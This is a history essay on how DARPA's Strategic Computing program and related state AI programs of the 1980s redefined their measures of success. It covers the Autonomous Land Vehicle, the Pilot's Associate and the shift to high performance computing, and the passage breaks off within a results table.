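# How State AI Programs Changed Their Own Measures of Success

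## What counts as changing a program's measure of success

Strategic Computing was a research program run from 1983 to 1993 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the US Department of Defense that pays for risky, long-range research. DARPA's plan of 28 October 1983, *Strategic Computing*, promised to give the United States "a broad line of machine intelligence technology". The agency would demonstrate the technology in a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for combat pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Ten years and about $1 billion later, the program's description no longer mentioned machine intelligence. The surviving work was called high performance computing, which meant very fast, mostly numerical computing, usually on many processors at once, for problems such as predicting the weather. In their history of the program, also titled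 *Strategic Computing* (2002), which DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, Roland and Shiman found that Congress never called for an accounting.

Other governments have also funded AI programs to achieve one goal and then judged them by another. These programs are state AI megaprojects, which are publicly backed programs, large for their country and time, that win support by promising a particular result in AI. A program is publicly backed if it depends on state money, guarantees, land, power, data or purchasing, whoever runs it.

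A program's named result matters more here than its size. DARPA had funded university research on computing since the 1960s as what Robert Cooper, its director in the early 1980s, called a "level of effort activity". Research centers submitted a budget each year and usually received the money. Such funding can be wasteful, but it can hardly miss its goal, since it has none beyond good research. A megaproject can miss its goal because it is meant to produce a specific result. Britain's Alvey Programme, for example, was meant to produce information technology that British firms could sell against foreign competition. Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, gives its estimated cost as £350 million over five years.

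### Goal, target, milestone and evaluation

Arguments about whether a program succeeded often run together four different things.

The goal that wins a program its funding is the result politicians think they are paying for. For Strategic Computing, that was national security and economic strength through intelligent machines. The demonstrations helped sell the program. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes them as systems "intended to appeal to the military services", with one each for the Army, the Navy and the Air Force.

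A technical target states the goal as something an engineer can measure. DARPA, for example, wanted a signal processor (a computer that handles raw data from radar, sonar and other sensors) that could perform a trillion operations per second by the end of the 1980s. A milestone is a dated intermediate result that should show whether the program is on course. The signal processor was supposed to reach a billion operations per second by 1986. The final evaluation is someone's judgment of the program at its end, by whatever measure that person chooses.

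A program can reach every milestone and still miss its goal. For example, a processor that performs a trillion operations per second may have no intelligence. DARPA's planners saw a small version of this problem when they wrote that, in testing a new computer design, it mattered more at first to learn which important problems the design suited than to make the prototype fast.

A program's success criterion is the result by which it said it should be judged. The criterion may be a goal or a target, and a fair evaluation has to begin by finding out which. That requires a baseline, a written record of the original goals, dates and costs that anyone can compare with later versions. Without one, people rely on memory. Roland and Shiman found that participants and observers always measured Strategic Computing "against the program they thought was intended", and their ideas of what was intended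 differed.

### The forms of redefinition

A redefinition is any change in a program's success criterion between its approval and its final evaluation. To see the forms it can take, suppose a ministry funds a ten-year program to build a machine that interprets speech in court as well as a human interpreter.

| Form | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | The program keeps the goal's name and measures only an easier part of it. | The ministry still reports on "court interpreting" but tests the machine only on printed traffic summonses. |
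| Substitution | The program replaces the original goal with a different one. | The ministry drops interpreting and builds a fast computing center for linguists. |
| Adding easier goals | The original goal stays, in the company of simpler ones. | The ministry adds "train 500 engineers" and "hold four conferences", then reports two goals out of three achieved. |
| Moving dates | The promised result stays the same and the deadline slips. | Year ten becomes year fifteen in a revised timetable. |
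| Retrospective criterion | Evaluators choose the measure of success after they know the results. | The machine fails in court, and the ministry, having counted its patents, declares patents the proper test. |
| Quiet ending | The program closes without a public account of its original goals. | The budget line lapses and no later document mentions interpreters. |

These forms can overlap. At its close, Strategic Computing combined a substitution with a quiet ending. Narrowing is probably the hardest to spot from outside, because the program keeps the same wording in its annual report but applies a narrower test. Moving a date is often the mildest change, but the date can be part of what the funder paid for. A machine that arrives five years late is worth much less to a government that wanted it before a rival had one.

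Changes made before a program is approved do not count. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and first conceived Strategic Computing, wrote in a September 1982 proposal that he expected only one or two specific applications to get far within six years. By October 1983, three military applications headed the plan. Congress had asked for something similar by making the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones, according to *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020). This was a large shift in emphasis, but the program's goals were still being negotiated, so the October 1983 plan is the sensible baseline.

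### Four questions about any change

Whether a change came before or after the results were known is a matter of degree in research, since some results arrive every month. The most important question is whether the people who made the change already knew how the program would score on the new measure. A manager who replaces a goal that looks out of reach with another that might also fail still risks failure, while one who adopts a measure on which the program has already done well does not.

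It matters who changed the measure, because their knowledge and motives differ. Managers know the work best but also have the most to lose from a bad evaluation. A legislature or ministry may change the goal for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a budget cut or a new rival. An outside evaluator who introduces a new measure may be correcting a poor one or favoring the program.

A program has told its funder about a change only if it explains that the old criterion no longer applies, and why, while the funder can still refuse to pay. Putting a new phrase into the next budget request is not enough. A program may also have several funders. Congress voted the money for Strategic Computing and DARPA managed it, while in Britain the government paid for half of the industrial research under Alvey and the companies paid for the rest.

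It also matters whether the program kept reporting results on its original criterion, which is the easiest safeguard to provide. If the invented ministry announces that it will now concentrate on written translation, readers need to know that its machine still garbles a third of all testimony, as well as the translation scores, to judge the switch for themselves.

Changing a goal is not a fault in itself. People set research goals before they know what is possible, and holding them to a goal that has turned out to be impossible or pointless wastes money. Kahn believed that research was too unpredictable for the detailed plan that Cooper wanted to sell. In the plan that emerged, DARPA warned that as the technology developed "the situation and thus the plan will change", and gave the example that an underwater vehicle might prove a better choice than a land vehicle. If DARPA had made that change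 openly, nobody could fairly have accused it of moving the goalposts.

Roland and Shiman argue that the builders of the Apollo spacecraft could plan because all the components were in hand or within reach. In a research program, they say, somebody must first invent the components, and no plan can settle in advance how they will fit together. This is a good argument for letting managers change course, but a much weaker excuse for not disclosing the change. Roland and Shiman themselves object that Strategic Computing escaped the critical review that spending $1 billion of public money warranted.

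Changing the measure of success also matters in practice because, when later funding depends on progress, whoever defines progress can influence the budget. DARPA's budget table gave figures for the first three years, but the amounts for 1987 and 1988 depended on the program's progress. The British government likewise tied its contribution to Alvey to the program's technical progress.

### The computing ideas of the early 1980s

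The planners of the 1980s programs drew on a small stock of ideas, and many of their targets make sense only in those terms.

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists. DARPA gave the example of someone finding the way through a city with a map and landmarks. Writing that person's steps and rules of thumb as computer rules would produce an expert system for local navigation. Systems of the time held about 2,000 rules on average and could apply 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA's planners wrote enthusiastically that such a system could show the reasoning behind its answer and that its users could change the rules quickly when circumstances changed. Salisbury is more critical of the earlier expert systems, which could handle only tightly defined inputs and were hard to update and maintain.

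In logic programming, the programmer writes statements for the computer to treat as true, instead of listing steps for it to carry out. For example, the statements might be that Anna is a parent of Ben, that Ben is a parent of Clara, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. When asked for Clara's grandparent, the computer proves from these statements that it is Anna. Each step in such a proof is an inference, and the designers of Japan's machines measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS.

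Both are kinds of symbolic computing, which deals with objects, words and the relations between them. Numerical computing is mostly multiplying and adding, as in processing a radar signal or simulating the weather. A machine that is excellent at one may be poor at the other, so a single figure for "speed" can mislead.

A parallel computer divides its work among many processors that run at the same time, while a conventional one carries out its instructions one after another. DARPA's planners estimated that applications such as computer vision needed about a thousand times more processing power than was available, and they did not expect conventional machines to provide it. But the work was hard to divide. In an example from DARPA's plan, a hundred processors might do a job only fifty times faster than one. Existing programming languages were also mostly unsuited to the task.

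### Japan's announcement and the responses to it

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry held a conference to announce a new national project. *Introduction to the fifth generation* records that the ministry planned a new generation of computers, the fifth by its own count, alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. Warren (1982), in *A view of the fifth generation and its impact*, described the aim as "highly innovative computer systems for the 1990s". The project combined the ideas above in one design, in which parallel machines would run logic programs for artificial intelligence.

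Foreign governments took the project very seriously. According to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the European delegations at the conference concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organizing industrial research, and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. The European Commission responded with ESPRIT, a joint research program for companies and universities. In Britain, a junior industry minister, John Butcher, told Parliament in July 1982 that the country supported the relevant subjects only "in a rather fragmentary way" (Hansard, 1982). He said he had appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to advise on what more to do. The government accepted the committee's main recommendations in April 1983. A member of the House of Lords asked that day how much Japan was now spending. The minister, Lord Trefgarne,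 had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report, but was sure the sum was "fairly substantial".

The American program was only partly a response to Japan. Roland and Shiman write that Kahn brought Cooper his idea for a big computing initiative in the fall of 1981, just as the Japanese were unveiling theirs, and that the timing was a coincidence. Kahn thought that microchips, computer design and artificial intelligence were all ready for rapid progress, and that university researchers had been short of money for years. Some of the alarm about Japan was real. Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared that Japan would bring American advances to market first, and he wrote to warn the heads of computer companies. American firms meanwhile set up a research consortium of their own, the Microelectronics and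 Computer Technology Corporation, which opened in September 1983 with nineteen members. Cooper came to believe that the Japanese project was no major threat, but it was still a very good way to get money from Congress. Kahn's 1982 proposal used competition with Japan to justify a budget of $648 million to $730 million.

Because of this shared origin, the Western programs had a second measure of success besides their technical goals, which was keeping up with Japan. A program could miss its own targets and still do well on that measure if the Japanese did worse. Roland and Shiman say that Strategic Computing was a great success for members of Congress who saw it as the answer to the Fifth Generation, since the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. They add that many other programs and companies deserve some of the credit, and that even some of Strategic Computing's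 supporters thought the Japanese had been on the wrong track from the start.

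## Strategic Computing: the Autonomous Land Vehicle and the Pilot's Associate

The targets of Strategic Computing came out of a dispute inside DARPA. Robert Kahn and Robert Cooper both wanted several hundred million dollars in new money for computing, but they disagreed about what to promise in return. Kahn wanted to build up the technology base, meaning general research and tools in chips, computer design and AI. He was sure useful applications would follow, but he would not say which ones or when. He liked to compare the work to Lewis and Clark's expedition, whose leaders could not have said in advance what they would find. Cooper, who had run a NASA research center, had to persuade Congress to fund the program, and he thought the phrase "technology base" would mean little to its members. He wanted to promise specific military systems, with target dates and milestones.

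Roland and Shiman trace the compromise through successive drafts. By May 1983 Kahn had accepted three applications: a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an autonomous underwater vehicle. But he left most of the work on them to a second phase and gave them only $130.5 million of the $689 million he proposed for the first. Cooper did not think he could sell this version either. When Kahn went into the hospital for surgery that September, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA from Xerox, rewrite the plan with more emphasis on the applications. A land vehicle replaced the underwater one. Kahn found the new version "punchy" and "inflammatory", but he agreed to supply the time lines Cooper wanted, provided no author's name appeared on the document. To draw them up, he asked specialists around the country where their fields could be in five or ten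 years with enough money.

The dates for the land vehicle were negotiated as much as predicted. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who defined the applications, asked experienced computer vision researchers what milestones were reasonable. He found their answers far too conservative and, as he recalled, "added twenty percent". The researchers objected strenuously, and they and Kelly settled on a schedule that he considered too easy and they considered too hard. Because the dates were a compromise, missing one is weak evidence of bad research.

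### One plan with two measures of success

The October 1983 plan contained both men's ideas, Kahn's in a pyramid diagram and Cooper's in time lines. The pyramid's lowest layer was infrastructure, such as networks and research computers. Above that came microelectronics, then computer architecture, "intelligent functions" such as vision and speech, and the three military applications. The overall goal, a broad base of machine intelligence technology, was at the top. The time lines gave dates for the results expected in each layer and each application over ten years.

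Kahn read the pyramid from the bottom up. Better chips would allow faster computers, which would make machine vision possible and eventually some useful vehicle. On this view, the program succeeds if every layer is much stronger after ten years and the vision software works in many different machines. Whether one vehicle drives across one field matters little. On the time lines, the program succeeds if a vehicle does a stated thing in a stated year, even if the vision software works only in that vehicle. Cooper could therefore see success in a demonstration that Kahn would consider a waste of time.

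Roland and Shiman call the two diagrams incompatible. The plan tried to reconcile them by arguing that the applications would "pull" the technology. For example, the vehicle's need for vision would set the agenda for vision research. The plan also warned that its charts were not a closed schedule of the kind that engineers had used for the Polaris missile. The budget was closer to Kahn's view than the text was. Of the $295 million planned for 1984 to 1986, $159 million was for the technology base. The military applications, which had sold the program, were to get $48 million, or 16 percent.

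### What the vehicle had to do

The planners described a robot scout. Given a destination up to 50 km away across open country, it would plan a route from a digital map, drive at up to 60 km/h, recognize landmarks and steer around obstacles. On arrival it would look for targets and report what it found. The planners estimated the computing it would need by scaling up from laboratory experiments.

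| | Estimate for the vehicle | Technology of 1983 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the expert system | About 6,500 rules | About 2,000 rules on average | About 3 times |
| Speed of the expert system | 7,000 rules a second | 50 to 100 rules a second | 70 to 140 times |
| Computing for vision | 10 to 100 billion instructions a second | 30 to 40 million on the most powerful conventional computers | About 250 to 3,300 times |

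All this equipment had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet, weigh less than 200 to 500 pounds and run on less than a kilowatt. The planners thought that meant cutting the weight, space and power of existing computers by a factor of ten to ten thousand. Their estimates were rough, and elsewhere in the same document they put the vision task at a trillion operations a second, at least ten times the figure in the table. As an example of the state of the art, they described a university robot that could find its way down a corridor past obstacles but needed 15 minutes of computing per meter to reanalyze the scene.

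The plan tied its dated objectives for machine vision to the vehicle. By fiscal year 1986 the software had to model simple terrain and recognize crude objects. By 1988 it had to match landmarks to a map in simple terrain, and by 1990 it had to handle landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain. The objective for 1992 was reconnaissance in a changing environment. These objectives specified the kinds of scene the software had to interpret but set no speeds or distances. DARPA's later tests of the vehicle mostly measured speed and distance.

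### The demonstrations

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month, $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. The vehicle was a diesel-powered box on eight wheels, fourteen feet long, with a video camera on top. The software searched each image for the edges of the road, calculated the center line and steered along it.

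The first demonstration took place in May 1985 at Martin Marietta's test site near Denver. The vehicle had to follow a kilometer of mostly straight paved road. The rules allowed it to navigate by dead reckoning for up to 25 percent of the time, whenever its vision system failed. It covered 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds, with 870 m (86 percent) under visual control. Its average speed was about 3.5 km/h, a slow walk. The plan had set targets of a top speed 17 times as high and a distance 49 times as long, over open country.

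The result was still impressive compared with the starting point. At 15 minutes a meter, the corridor robot would have needed more than ten days to cover the same distance. DARPA claimed that its vehicle had driven 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous one.

The demonstration of November 1985 was harder. The vehicle had to reach 10 km/h on a straight stretch, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h, stop at a T-intersection, turn around and drive the course in the other direction. The rules no longer allowed it to override its vision system. Martin Marietta added a laser scanner that measured the distance to whatever lay ahead, and the vehicle passed, but it behaved erratically. The engineers attributed this to the complexity of a system with at least 25,000 lines of code running on ten processors. After they overhauled the vision software, the demonstration of June 1986 went so well that Kelly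 repeated it for the press a few weeks later.

In November 1987 the vehicle reached the required 20 km/h and averaged 14 km/h, above the required 10. It also steered around plastic trash cans in the road at up to 8 km/h. Its top speed of 20 km/h was a third of the top speed in the plan, and it was still driving on a road.

The run that came closest to the mission in the plan took place outside the formal demonstrations. In the summer of 1987 a team from Hughes, another contractor, brought its own route-planning and obstacle-avoidance software to Denver. The vehicle then drove cross-country on a route it had selected from a digital map, avoiding gullies, bushes, rock outcrops and steep slopes. According to Roland and Shiman, no autonomous vehicle had done this before.

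### How the deadlines displaced the research

The vehicle met its scheduled tests, but general machine vision, which those tests were supposed to encourage, made much less progress. One reason was the order in which DARPA signed its contracts. Martin Marietta started work in August 1984, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did not get its vision contract until August 1985, and three other research groups did not join until well into 1986. The builders could not wait for technology that did not exist, so they bought most components off the shelf.

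DARPA also added demonstrations to its original plan. In late 1984 it scheduled the May 1985 demonstration for six months before the first planned test. Roland and Shiman suggest it may have done so to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. In December 1985 DARPA added a yearly preview of the technology for the next full demonstration. Kelly was meanwhile inviting reporters to watch the vehicle run. The vehicle became the showcase of Strategic Computing, and a public failure could have damaged the whole program.

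Under this pressure, Martin Marietta concentrated on whatever the next test required, as its choice of road-following software shows. The "vanishing point" program had worked in the laboratory, but on the real road it sometimes showed the road folding back underneath itself. The engineers replaced it with "flat earth", which assumed the road was perfectly flat, so it ran quickly but worked only on flat ground. "Hill and dale" handled uneven ground but not curves. "Zero bank" could handle both, but it was too slow for the vehicle's computers, and the team put it off to a later phase.

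Shadows, patches of new asphalt, tracked-in dirt and the glitter of pebbles in low autumn sun also caused trouble. An observer from a DARPA support contractor worried that the demonstrations were encouraging Martin Marietta to cut corners with programs like "flat earth". Another company's obstacle-avoidance program was so specialized that it worked only on roads, so its makers could not test it in a parking lot. By contrast, the vehicle's engineers concluded from their first demonstration that "too much time was wasted doing things not appropriate to proof of concept".

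The program's goal narrowed in practice, though no one announced a new one. The vehicle's official purpose was still cross-country reconnaissance, but the daily work shrank to following a particular road in Colorado. The emphasis on speed made the narrowing worse. To make its software run faster, Martin Marietta had to neglect some problems that are easier to study in a slow vehicle, such as how best to divide an image into meaningful regions.

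University researchers lost the use of the vehicle as well. DARPA had intended them to try out experimental vision programs on it, and Martin Marietta planned to offer it as a "national test bed". But in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, the company's own staff ran more than 400 tests, and the engine wore out before the end of the year. Denver was far from most universities, and the researchers could not send their programs over the ARPANET, DARPA's computer network, because Martin Marietta had no connection to it. The company's computers also did not run Unix, the operating system most academics used, so someone at the site had to adapt each program by hand. Charles Thorpe, who led the road-following work at Carnegie Mellon University, feared that the researchers would become mere subcontractors for the demonstrations.

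Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had expected something like this and had already arranged for Carnegie Mellon to run experiments on its own small vehicles. In May 1985, with his support, the university proposed a larger vehicle, which became NavLab. Kelly resisted because he doubted there was enough money for more than one test vehicle. Carnegie Mellon offered to convert two Chevrolet vans for less than $1.2 million, but it got only one because DARPA's budget was shrinking.

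Carnegie Mellon's van carried computers and sensors, as well as the graduate students working on it. In early tests it moved at 10 cm a second, about a tenth of the speed of the May 1985 demonstration and far too slow to pass the official vehicle's tests. But its team faced no public deadlines and could try ideas that might not work. During 1986 Carnegie Mellon began to pass useful software to Martin Marietta, including programs for planning a path and detecting obstacles. The official vehicle came to depend partly on this work because its own schedule had left no time for it.

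Roland and Shiman conclude that the land vehicle stifled technology instead of pulling it forward. Much evidence supports this, but the deadlines were not the only cause of the narrow software. As late as 1991, the Carnegie Mellon team, which did not have those deadlines, still found that no single vision system could handle every kind of road. Its next vehicle drove at up to 62 miles an hour on a highway with the help of neural networks, which learn from examples and which Strategic Computing had discounted. General machine vision was much harder than the planners had supposed and would probably have been late on any schedule. The demonstrations mainly determined which small part of the problem researchers worked on.

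### The end of the land vehicle

On 6 November 1987, the day after the vehicle's best demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers came to Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for a show. Kanade was right about the shopping, but he was hardly neutral, since he helped lead the vision work at Carnegie Mellon, which ran the rival vehicle.

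On the panel's recommendation, DARPA quietly abandoned the milestones and stopped developing the vehicle, but kept it as a test bed for outside researchers. This redefinition of success was unusual because the vehicle had just passed the tests that DARPA gave up, so nobody could accuse the agency of hiding a failed demonstration. But dropping the milestones also ended the annual comparison between the vehicle and the plan's goals, when the vehicle had reached a third of the intended speed.

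The new criterion was reasonable, since serving as a test bed had always been one of the project's purposes, but the vehicle did badly on it. Few researchers wanted to use the machine, and many preferred to collect images from its sensors and take them back to their laboratories. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed alone would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army, which should have been the customer, had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle. One officer complained that the machine was an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency and while the head of its computing office was moving money from applications to high performance computing.

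The Navy had been far more closely involved in battle management, the third application. By 1987 it was routinely using an expert system from that project to track the readiness of its ships in the Pacific. The system did in ninety minutes what had taken the fleet's staff fifteen hours. Its users had helped set its requirements and could judge the results themselves, so a showpiece demonstration mattered less.

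Roland and Shiman wrote in their 2002 book that no NavLab could yet do what the 1983 plan had promised, though the NavLabs were far more capable than any autonomous vehicle that had existed when the program began. The book appeared two years before DARPA's first Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. Cooper's robot scout did not exist, but the technology base had improved a great deal, as Kahn wanted.

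### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate was a proposed electronic crew member for a combat aircraft. It would watch the plane's systems, assess threats, revise the mission plan, suggest tactics and talk with the pilot. The 1983 plan gave few figures for it and set no performance target comparable to the land vehicle's 50 km at 60 km/h. The planners wrote that monitoring the basic flight systems alone could take several thousand rules, which the computer would have to process perhaps 100 times faster than existing technology allowed.

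The description of the work that the Air Force prepared during 1985 and 1986 was also loose. One Air Force scientist recalled "an almost philosophical document rather than one of specific tasking". That gave the engineers freedom to explore, but later evaluators had no fixed standard to apply. The design called for five expert systems that would work together to cover mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot.

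In February 1986 DARPA and the Air Force chose two competing teams, one led by Lockheed, with $13.2 million, and one led by McDonnell Aircraft, with $8.8 million. Each company paid half the cost of its work, hoping the work would help it win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

In March 1988 McDonnell's team did poorly, while Lockheed's system performed very well in a simulated cockpit. According to the Good Science Project, a group concerned with how governments fund research, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission as the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, so it was six times too slow for a real aircraft.

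The developers did not regard this as a failure. They had not run all the software on the fastest machines available, and they expected to move it to parallel computers around 1990. They meant the demonstration to show that several expert systems could work together to give sensible advice, and it did. Captain Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, later called the demonstration "the pinnacle of the program".

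Soon afterward DARPA changed the goal. According to Roland and Shiman, it ordered the Air Force to stop experimenting and use available computers to develop a product ready for an existing aircraft. The order shocked Lizza and others on the project. Until then, he recalled, they had been free to "explore, create, postulate, and fail". The pressure came from a presidential commission on defense management, which in 1986 had recommended that DARPA build more prototypes for use in the field, and from politicians who wanted to see results from military research. DARPA also moved the Pilot's Associate out of Strategic Computing and into an office for prototypes.

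The Good Science Project attributes the change of criterion to the Air Force, which it says was so pleased with the 1988 demonstration that it decided to aim for a system that could help fly missions within three years. Roland and Shiman do not attribute the change to the Air Force, and their account is more convincing because it explains why the Air Force's own scientists were surprised. The Air Force may well have welcomed a product it could use, however.

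Unlike most redefinitions, this one made the program's test harder, at least on paper, because a product for a real cockpit has to work in real time and under combat conditions. The engineers responded by attempting less. They replaced Lockheed's original design, a loose and easily extended arrangement of separate expert systems that shared their findings, with a more tightly connected and conventional one that had a better chance of running fast enough. Another demonstration, in November 1989, showed that the system could reason with imperfect sensor data. The team also rewrote some of its programs in faster languages.

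Lockheed demonstrated the final system in June 1992. The official verdict was an "unqualified success". Lizza and other insiders called the program a failure, and Lizza wrote that the behavior of the cockpit displays was "anything but intelligent or intuitive". The two verdicts probably rest on different criteria. A system that ran on available hardware could satisfy the order to build something practical, but Lizza thought it did not behave like the intelligent associate described in the 1983 plan.

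Whether the project succeeded also depends on whether it is judged by Kahn's measure or Cooper's. The cockpit needed speech recognition that worked in severe noise, and the plan targeted a 200-word vocabulary for 1989. By 1987 Texas Instruments had built a 200-word system for connected speech, and pilots were testing it in F-16 fighters. Kahn could have counted that as a success for the technology base even if the rest of the associate never flew. But Cooper had promised Congress the associate itself, and no version of it had entered operational use by the end of the 1990s.

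## Strategic Computing: from machine intelligence to high performance computing

By 1987 Strategic Computing had four applications that were not in the 1983 plan. Roland and Shiman think these suited the available technology better than the original three, because DARPA added them after learning more about what that technology could do. One of them, AirLand Battle Management, was meant to cut the time an Army corps needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours. Two others were meant to find military targets, one in radar images and one in aerial and satellite photographs. The fourth was a set of "smart weapons" meant to find and attack targets far behind enemy lines.

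Some of the added goals were easier. Both image projects continued work that predated Strategic Computing, and the photograph project only had to show that automatic interpretation was feasible. The smart weapons were difficult because they needed a powerful computer about the size of a soup can. All four new projects competed with the original applications for money.

The Reagan administration asked for $142 million for the program's 1986 budget, but after budget cuts and a congressional earmark DARPA had only $104 million to spend as it wished. The cuts slowed the work, and some application teams never received the parallel computers they were expecting. Some insiders also blame the cuts for the program's later disappointments, but parallel computing made faster progress than AI even though its 1986 budget ended up about 38 percent below plan and AI's only about 8 percent below.

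The technical goals shrank as well. The early hope for expert systems was 30,000 rules, running at 12,000 rules a second. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, Frederick Hayes-Roth, whose company Teknowledge held one of DARPA's main expert system contracts, gave the goal as 10,000 rules or more. His 1992 revision of the article predicted no speeds. A 1987 plan for the second half of the program dropped the most ambitious objective for machine vision, reconnaissance in a changing environment. Saul Amarel had run DARPA's computing office since 1985. According to Salisbury, he thought general-purpose AI had been too ambitious from the start and steered the program toward narrower military uses.

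### Jack Schwartz's case against the AI program

In the fall of 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, succeeded Amarel. He compared DARPA to a swimmer struggling toward a chosen destination whatever the current, and wanted it to act like a surfer waiting for a good wave.

An IBM official had told Schwartz that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframe computers. DARPA's budget was small by comparison, so Schwartz thought it should look for technical trends that a modest sum could help along. He did not count AI among them, because computers were still too slow for it and methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones. He compared the AI effort to trying to row to the moon, which would be impossible with any number of rowers. He thought more money would not help until somebody had a new idea,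 and "you can't create it by a crash program".

He was especially critical of expert systems. He thought they succeeded through clever programming for one task at a time, without any general principle behind them. If he was right, nobody could yet build the generic expert system the program needed, one tool that would serve many applications.

Schwartz toured the contractors and made them justify their funding, sometimes in fifteen minutes or less. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers gave him a half-hour presentation quantifying their progress in speech recognition, autonomous navigation and language processing. He replied that he saw no improvement. When they asked what he meant, he said he saw no new ideas, which was a different test from the performance measures they had presented.

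The AI and robotics budget of Schwartz's office fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. But he gave more money to speech recognition and to Carnegie Mellon's NavLab, and he started new work on neural networks and machine learning. Robert Simpson, one of DARPA's AI managers, fought the cuts with a list of more than eighty AI systems that were in use or in prototype. The list showed that AI was useful, but it did not address Schwartz's main point that each system had to be built almost from scratch.

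Schwartz's diagnosis of AI has held up better than his metaphor of parallel computing as a wave for DARPA to ride. DARPA had spent several years helping to develop the field. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *High Performance Computing* (1993) that before DARPA backed parallel processing, scientists had largely ignored it and few manufacturers sold parallel machines. Schwartz was also an interested party, since he had helped develop a parallel computer at his university and had first dealt with DARPA when he applied for Strategic Computing money to support it.

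An agency that picks its goals from fields that are already advancing is also hard to evaluate, because it will usually meet those goals. A fair judge would have to ask how much of the advance would have happened without the agency's money.

### The second plan

By the fall of 1988 Congress was paying special attention to Strategic Computing, and Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who became the agency's director the next year, worried that the program had no obvious end and no headline-grabbing breakthrough in sight. In 1989 he made Schwartz put Stephen Squires, the manager of the parallel computing work, in charge of the program. That spring Squires set out to write its fifth annual report but ended up with a plan for a second phase, from 1990 to 1995.

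The new plan kept the pyramid diagram and time lines of 1983, but moved machine intelligence from its own level of the pyramid into "software". Squires added computer networking, which DARPA had kept outside the program, and required every project to produce something that other projects or outside users could use. He also removed most of the military language. The Cold War was ending, and economic competition with Japan now worried Washington more than the Soviet Union did.

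DARPA never released this plan, so Congress could not compare it with the 1983 version when deciding whether to keep funding the program. Roland and Shiman found that nobody gave Congress a formal explanation of the program's record or its future. The last annual report appeared in November 1988, and Fields did not mention Strategic Computing by name at the budget hearings of March 1990.

The program's funding fell from a peak of $132 million in 1988 to less than $100 million in 1990. Salisbury writes that its original AI goals had disappeared entirely by 1990, which is fair, but DARPA continued to fund AI research after it had stopped telling Congress what that research was supposed to achieve. Barry Boehm, who took over the computing office in November 1989, restored the AI funding that Schwartz had cut and started several small, practical applications.

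### The move to high performance computing

Meanwhile, a larger program was developing outside DARPA. In the early 1980s American scientists complained that they could not get enough time on supercomputers, and in 1983 only three universities owned one. Several federal agencies began planning a joint response. In November 1987 the White House science office published a strategy for high performance computing, with Squires as executive secretary.

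The strategy borrowed a good deal from Strategic Computing, including the idea that the government would buy prototype parallel computers and let researchers use them. But it left out AI and stressed networks. It replaced military applications with "grand challenges", scientific problems that needed enormous amounts of calculation, such as predicting the climate, designing drugs and simulating nuclear fusion. President George H. W. Bush signed the High Performance Computing Act on 9 December 1991. For 1993, ten agencies had a combined budget of about $800 million for the initiative, and DARPA had the largest share, $275 million.

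Roland and Shiman describe the grand challenges as problems collected to fit a solution that Squires already had. This is partly right, since DARPA's managers could be fairly confident of doing well on the new measure. By 1988 the Connection Machine, a parallel computer that DARPA had supported, could perform several billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems. But scientists had wanted faster numerical computers for years, and the problems were worth solving regardless of who benefited from their selection.

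Congress also knew what it was funding this time. Committees held hearings on high performance computing, and members argued over which department should lead it. They could judge the new goal on its merits, but nobody told them it had replaced an earlier one.

GAO published its review on 17 May 1993, six weeks before Strategic Computing closed. The House Armed Services Committee had asked how DARPA distributed advanced computers, how it dealt with researchers, and whether it struck the right balance between hardware and software. None of these questions concerned machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman say that GAO noticed DARPA's sleight of hand, but the report's executive summary does not mention machine intelligence. The introduction lists practical experience with parallel computers as one of Strategic Computing's original goals. The 1983 program did include that experience, but as a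 step toward intelligent machines.

GAO was sharply critical of DARPA on the questions it did ask. It found that DARPA had helped place 44 computers made by Intel and 24 made by Thinking Machines, the maker of the Connection Machine, but had taken no part in any major purchase of new machines from their main rivals at the time. It also found that the software was still too primitive to make massively parallel computers useful, and that DARPA published no detailed progress reports. The criticism had some effect. GAO later recorded that DARPA had put a database of project results online and had held its first public symposium on the program in March 1994.

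The new program's goals soon changed too. A later GAO report, also titled *High Performance Computing*, says the administration widened the initiative in 1993 to include applications with a more direct and immediate effect on the "information superhighway".

Strategic Computing itself ended on 30 June 1993. According to Roland and Shiman, only the accountants noticed.

### Results against the original goals

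Since DARPA never scored the program against its original goals, the table below does so from the results that Roland and Shiman report.

| Area | Original goal | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Recognize 10,000 words of continuous, natural speech from any speaker, in moderate noise | 1,000 words at 94 percent accuracy in 1989 | Large advance, full goal doubtful |
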